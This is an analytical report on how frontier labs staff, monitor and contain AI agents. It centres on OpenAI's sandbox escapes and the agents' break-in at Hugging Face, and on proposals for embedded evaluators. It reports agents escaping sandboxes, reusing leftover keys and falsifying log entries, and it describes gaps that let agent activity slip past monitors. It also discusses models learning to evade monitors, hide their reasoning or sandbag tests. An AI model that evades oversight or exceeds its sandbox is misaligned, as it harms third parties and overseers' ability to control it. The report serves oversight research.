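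The plan adds sensors on individual machines and decoys that no legitimate program should touch. It also includes a tool to find and halt evaluation runs across the company by type of task or agent. The tool would have been useful in July, when OpenAI shut down the research models and then discovered that it had missed a copy.

The part on alignment includes thresholds at which staff must intervene during training. The part on incident response sets out who must join the response to a misbehaving agent and who may approve a restart. Trained people will have to build these controls, write the thresholds and keep both up to date, and OpenAI hasn't said how many it has assigned.

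By November OpenAI had gone further on internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. A complete ban needs much less expert attention than a list of exceptions, so it is a good choice for a company short of experts.

### AI as the first reader of alerts

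AI systems now triage almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before human analysts see them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Some detections also trigger limited automatic responses, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. In August OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models".

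Agents are monitored in stages. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use.

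OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity, so it could continue for an hour after being flagged even if everyone followed the rules. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The incident of 20 September is a better test, because OpenAI hadn't seen that case when it designed the monitors. The monitors detected the incident quickly, but the automatic stop then failed.

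#### How many alerts can people read?

Suppose a developer carries out a million agent runs a week, and its monitors flag 0.1 per cent of them for a person to read. That is 1,000 alerts. At ten minutes each:

1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

A week has 168 hours, so one reviewer on duty at all times would seem to be just enough. But alerts don't arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly ten minutes, a standard formula gives the average time an alert waits in the queue. Here ρ is the share of time for which the reviewer is busy:

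ρ = 166.7 / 168 ≈ 0.992

average wait = 10 minutes × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) ≈ 625 minutes

That wait is more than ten hours, which would make a 30-minute limit meaningless. With two reviewers always on duty, the average wait falls below five minutes. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes more than eight full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. This calculation covers only one kind of alert.

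Misbehaving agents also tend to set off alerts together. If 700 agents joined an attack within an hour and each triggered an alert, reading the alerts separately at ten minutes each would take about 117 hours. If software grouped them as one event, a person would have only one decision to make. Grouping related alerts is probably the most useful thing AI triage can do for a small team, because it saves the most time when the team is busiest.

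If people read only the alerts that an AI triage tool passes on, they will never learn which real alerts it closed. They can check by reading a random sample of the closed ones. If all the alerts in a sample of 300 are harmless, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the closed alerts were real. At ten minutes per alert, this check takes 50 hours, and a company that skips it to save staff time won't know how well its triage works.

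#### The batch that an AI search missed

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on agents for its July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the search missed the fourth break-in.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 1.5 million hours, the work of about 850 people for a year, so hiring reviewers was not a realistic alternative.

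In July the problem seems to have been which transcripts the agents searched rather than how well they read them, and more careful reading can't correct for transcripts a model never receives. A complete list of test environments with possible internet access would have let staff check what the search covered, but someone still has to make and maintain that list.

#### When the monitor is right and the person is wrong

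Adding a human reviewer doesn't always make a system more reliable, as Anthropic found when its reviewers dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it now requires every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. The owners know best what a task is meant to do, but they also want their environments back in use. It would be safer to let them explain a flag and have someone else decide whether to dismiss it.

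### Models that test their own sandboxes

Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, is OpenAI's most detailed account of the same practice. It groups the testing agents' findings under three headings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated from one another.

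*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents discovered previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the September incident. In July, OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations after two days, while another route out was still open. OpenAI reported these results itself, but finding unknown flaws before a restart is a clear improvement on finding them afterwards.

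One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its maintainers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time, so users of the released version stayed exposed. An ordinary patching team would have had no reason to act, because there was no public warning and no update to install.

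#### Can a model check its own container?

A model is in some ways the ideal tester because it has the same abilities as the agents the sandbox has to hold. If it can't find a way out, a similar model may not find one either. It can also repeat the test after every network change, which would be impractical for a human red team.

The comparison holds only if the test uses computing and agents on a scale similar to the attack it represents. OpenAI found that agents using an enormous amount of reasoning were the main drivers of its July break-in, and about 1,200 of them pooled their discoveries. A single tester running for an afternoon would be a poor stand-in. OpenAI says that the tests it ran before training resumed used large amounts of computing and teams of agents, which partly answers this objection. A more capable model will need a new test even if the old one went well.

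An AI tester might also fail to report what it finds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company may underestimate its models' covert abilities. The report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors in the argument but would do little to reassure a reader who doubts that Claude is trustworthy.

Developers can measure a tester by planting flaws for it to find. Suppose staff plant 20 and the tester reports 15 of them, along with six genuine flaws that nobody knew about. If it finds genuine flaws at the same rate, the estimated number of genuine flaws is:

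6 / (15 / 20) = 8

About two flaws would remain. This estimate is probably too low, since the flaws people know how to plant tend to be easier to find than the ones they have overlooked. But it would still be a serious problem if a tester missed most of the planted flaws, whether it lacked the skill or deliberately underperformed.

Monitoring a model during training raises a further difficulty that few security engineers will have met. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. To avoid giving its model that incentive, Anthropic modified its escape classifier before using it in training. OpenAI's September guidelines advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that conceals its intentions. The guidelines also recommend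 storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, which keeps the record useful even if an agent gets past every other safeguard.

In its November post, OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. The same reasoning applies to tests by AI models. A network that is physically or logically cut off from the internet gives some protection even if the testing model was wrong, whereas a second model from the same family may repeat the first one's mistake.

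### Repairs are slower than discoveries

Finding flaws quickly helps only if somebody can fix them. Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, looks for flaws in open-source software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that on 25 October Patch the Planet's public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 software projects. Trail of Bits and its partners had written 679 patches, of which the software projects had accepted 466. The other 1,316 findings still had no patch.

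Not every finding is a serious flaw. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, so a company that controls its own code should be able to patch it faster. But patches need checking wherever they come from. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that projects had already accepted and found that the changes introduced 21 new faults, about one for every six. Most of the faults broke some function of the program, and none weakened a security protection.

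The gap grows as the tools become more powerful. In mid-October, an unreleased OpenAI model and the software around it examined 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), the system reproduced 1,724 of them and showed that 948 would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each of those 948 flaws.

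OpenAI believes that AI-written patches can be correct "with human expert-guided iteration", a more careful claim than the headline, which credits the system with patching those 948 flaws. Security researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before anyone reports the flaw to Linux's maintainers. The system reproduced the flaws within 30 hours, but if review took two hours per flaw, one specialist would need nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year of work, to review them all.

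Flaws discovered by other people add to the queue. The Indian Express cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. OpenAI now advises assuming that anyone with an ordinary account on an outdated operating system already has full control of it, at least if the attacker is well resourced. A capable agent in a container is in much the same position. A developer that can't install kernel fixes almost as soon as they appear would do better to move its agents into virtual machines than to buy another tool for finding flaws.

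## How could an outsider judge whether a developer has enough expertise?

An outsider can't yet judge with much confidence whether a developer has enough expertise, because developers publish few of the figures needed. The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face break-in and the few tests that outsiders have run inside a developer.

Six indicators would help outsiders judge a developer's expertise if developers published them regularly, although all of them can mislead. They are the number of specialists relative to the agent workload, the share of sandbox designs that a specialist reviews before use, how long the developer takes to recognize a compromise, the time from an alert to a shutdown, repeat failures, and independent test results.

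### Staff and design reviews

The number of security specialists relative to the agent workload is more relevant than security's share of all employees, but the comparison depends on how one measures the workload. Suppose two developers each have 20 people who secure sandboxes. The first does a million runs a week in 10 standard environments, and the second does 100,000 a week in 400 environments that various research teams built. The second has ten times as many specialists per run but only one for every 20 environments, while the first has two for each environment. The second is probably worse protected, because each environment has its own network rules and exceptions to check.

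The share of designs reviewed before use shows how often a specialist saw a design in time to change it, but it leaves out environments that nobody listed. A developer that reviewed all 200 environments on its list could report 100 per cent while ten more ran unreviewed at outside evaluators. Anthropic's hardening effort also missed environments at outside evaluators. A company could also reach 100 per cent with five-minute reviews, so it helps to ask how many reviews led to a change. If none of the 200 did, the reviewers were probably approving whatever they received.

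Reviews also go out of date. OpenAI notes that gaps often open when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, or when someone changes a system without realising that it matters for security. A useful figure would therefore count only designs that a specialist has reviewed since their last significant change.

### How long OpenAI took

OpenAI's timeline allows anyone to calculate several delays. All times are in UTC.

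| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise to recognition | Agents gain administrator rights over the package server, 26 June, 20:15 | Responders open a security incident, 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days, less 25 minutes |
| Alert to taking the server offline | Alert about scanning, 27 June | 5 July | About 8 days |
| Internet access to the connection with Hugging Face | Agents get online through the rebuilt server, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, 20 July | 12 days |
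| Alert to first shutdown of runs | Alert about accounts connected with the server, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The nine-day delay came mostly from a decision to let the run continue. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, between roughly 4 and 28 hours after the agents took over the server. Nearly all the remaining time passed after on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

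The twelve-day delay came mostly from a lack of detection. OpenAI's account mentions no alert between 8 July and 19 July, about eleven and a half days. After the alert, OpenAI made the connection in less than 36 hours. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved.

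A shortage of staff could have contributed to both delays. A responder with 50 other alerts to read may accept the first innocent explanation, and the few engineers who build monitoring may be too busy to extend it to evaluations. But a well-staffed team could have had the same delays if its rules were unclear or its managers had decided that evaluations didn't need monitoring. More responders would have done little to shorten the eleven and a half days, because there was no alert for them to respond to.

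To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need to see the responders' messages from 27 June and know whether anyone had asked to extend the monitoring and been refused.

#### When the clock starts and stops

The results also depend on how recognition is defined. It is a useful measure only if it means recognition by someone who can stop the activity. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May, about when the agents first did so through the package server. If that counts, OpenAI recognised the problem almost immediately, but the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't understand the agents' messages in early July.

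"Shutdown" has the same problem, because a company could truthfully publish any of several times for it. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI began stopping runs within six hours and had blocked new ones by the next day. Four days after the alert, it reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but it took ten days to find and stop one more copy. A company could also shorten its shutdown time by stopping every run that raises an alert, so it should publish the share of false alarms too.

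An outsider can measure detection delays only for compromises that somebody eventually finds. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in about seven months after it happened, while collecting material for an outside investigation. If it had never found the transcripts of that break-in, its published record would look better. A company that searches its old records carefully will tend to report longer delays than one that doesn't, so a long delay is sometimes a sign that the company searched honestly.

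### Repeat failures and independent tests

Agents got past OpenAI's limits through the same package server in May, June and July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left on the server.

In each of these failures, the sandbox depended on a server that could reach the internet. OpenAI could still describe most of them as separate problems, because they involved different flaws, several of them previously unknown. An outsider would see the pattern by counting failures by the control that failed rather than by flaw.

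Independent tests are the strongest of the six indicators because the developer doesn't choose what counts as a success. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic. But CNA reported an estimate from METR and Redwood's pilot inside OpenAI which implies that 6 to 25 per cent of agent traffic from the more capable models was not eligible for monitoring. The two figures may cover different kinds of activity, so OpenAI's wasn't necessarily wrong, but someone who had seen only that figure would have been far too reassured.

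A capable tester with enough time will usually find flaws, so finding some doesn't alone show that a developer lacks expertise. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing a single setting could remove an agent's activity from the monitoring, and the system missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

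Outsiders can learn more about a developer's expertise from how it responds to such findings, but they can't yet check OpenAI's response because METR and Redwood have not verified its repairs.

### The limits of the Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the break-in covered the agents' behaviour well but barely examined OpenAI's security. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

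They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, some incomplete. They estimated that their data covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, which is a good basis for conclusions about what the agents did that week.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the agents' conduct and the design of the test. None covered why on-call staff had let a run continue in June. Wijk and colleagues confirm that OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and the extent of the compromise were out of scope. The formal period began on 26 June, earlier than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators interviewed nine researchers.

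The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. The delays in the table therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but OpenAI's side had hired it as an adviser. Hugging Face has independently confirmed one date near the end of the attack, 13 July, when it cut off the agents' access.

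The records may not be completely reliable. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified as experiments. The investigators found only small, obvious examples, but they couldn't rule out changes to the message board's records, because by 19 July agents had enough access to make them. Anyone who calculates a delay from logs also relies on the developer to have protected those logs from its agents.

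#### Was the investigation independent?

The investigators accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

The investigators also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how serious the limits were. One was reminded of an inquiry he considered a cover-up, while another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

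The second reader makes the stronger argument about the agents' behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent account of how well its security staff performed.

### What embedded evaluators could check

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee. Charnock and colleagues propose that such assessments cover the security controls around internal agents, including these three areas:

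- **Sandboxes.** Evaluators would direct capable models to attempt escapes from the sandboxes in actual use. They would also review how the developer decides which agents need a sandbox, and whether staff follow those rules. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents have one.
- **Egress.** They would check what can leave an agent's environment and whether an agent that took over a supporting service, such as a package server, could reach the internet. They would also measure how long a successful escape goes undetected.
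- **Permissions.** They would compare each agent's tools, credentials, data and computing with what its task requires, and examine who approves increases.

These proposals would produce several of the missing indicators, including how long it takes to recognize a compromise under controlled conditions. The paper's lists of evidence for monitoring and security controls don't include the number or training of security staff, but evaluators could still learn a good deal about both. For example, records of permission changes may show whether a specialist examined each request or one person approved 80 in an afternoon.

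Charnock and colleagues say they know of no one who has tried this kind of assessment. Evaluators would need access to settings that could help an attacker, so developers may refuse.

#### Why developers hold back

Developers also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. An evaluator's findings could also create legal trouble. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a developer might expect a similar order. Attackers can also target evaluators. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

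Other industries have found ways to manage such risks. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the relevant systems. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar restrictions for AI evaluators, along with company-owned devices and supervised visits.

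These concerns are a weak reason for a company to withhold what share of its staff work in security, what share of its sandbox designs specialists reviewed last quarter, or how long it took to recognise a compromise it has since repaired.

### The pledges so far

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, regardless of what other developers did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support rather than making a commitment.

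There is little evidence so far of how the arrangements work in practice. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report on an embedded assessment that began after the pledges. It does include the pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, which ended in August, and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR may have work under way that it has not yet published, and two months is a short time to arrange access, carry out an assessment and agree on what can be published.

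The pilot shows what terms OpenAI has accepted before. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI accompanied the two evaluators on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect more openness in future.

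Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would say whether anything removed was important to their conclusions. The pilot's terms fell well short of this. If the new arrangements resemble the pilot's, outsiders may learn very little, even if the developers learn a lot about their weaknesses.

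### What the rules require

Some laws now require outside scrutiny of frontier developers, but the provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite don't set a standard for a developer's own security staff. The table compares those provisions with the companies' voluntary commitments.

| Rule or commitment | Is it binding? | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, Appendix 3.5 | On companies that choose to sign the code | Adequately qualified independent evaluators must test models | The competence of outside evaluators |
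| Illinois SB 315, published framework | Yes, for large frontier developers | The developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them | Procedures |
| Illinois SB 315, annual audit | Yes, for large frontier developers | An outside auditor must check compliance with that section of the law | Compliance |
| California SB 53, internal use | Yes | The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Risks |
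| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on embedded evaluators | No | Independent evaluators get employee-like access | Whatever the parties agree |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No | A named officer oversees the allocation of sufficient resources | Staff and budget, without a number |

The only numerical staffing standard among these companies' commitments was Anthropic's estimate of 5–10 per cent, which it wrote for itself and later dropped.

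A legal staffing quota would have the same weaknesses as that estimate, which is a good reason for a law to focus on results instead. But under such a law, a shortage of experts may become visible only after an agent has got into somebody else's systems.

California's summaries don't solve this problem, because they contain the developer's own assessment of its risks. The EU provision doesn't solve it either, because a well-qualified evaluator can test a model thoroughly without seeing the network rules around the developer's other agents.

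The Illinois audit could examine more, depending on how much of a developer's framework it covers. If a developer committed in its framework to having a specialist review every sandbox before use, an auditor could ask for the list of sandboxes and the dated reviews. A developer that committed only to "appropriate" security might pass even if it reviewed just half its sandboxes.
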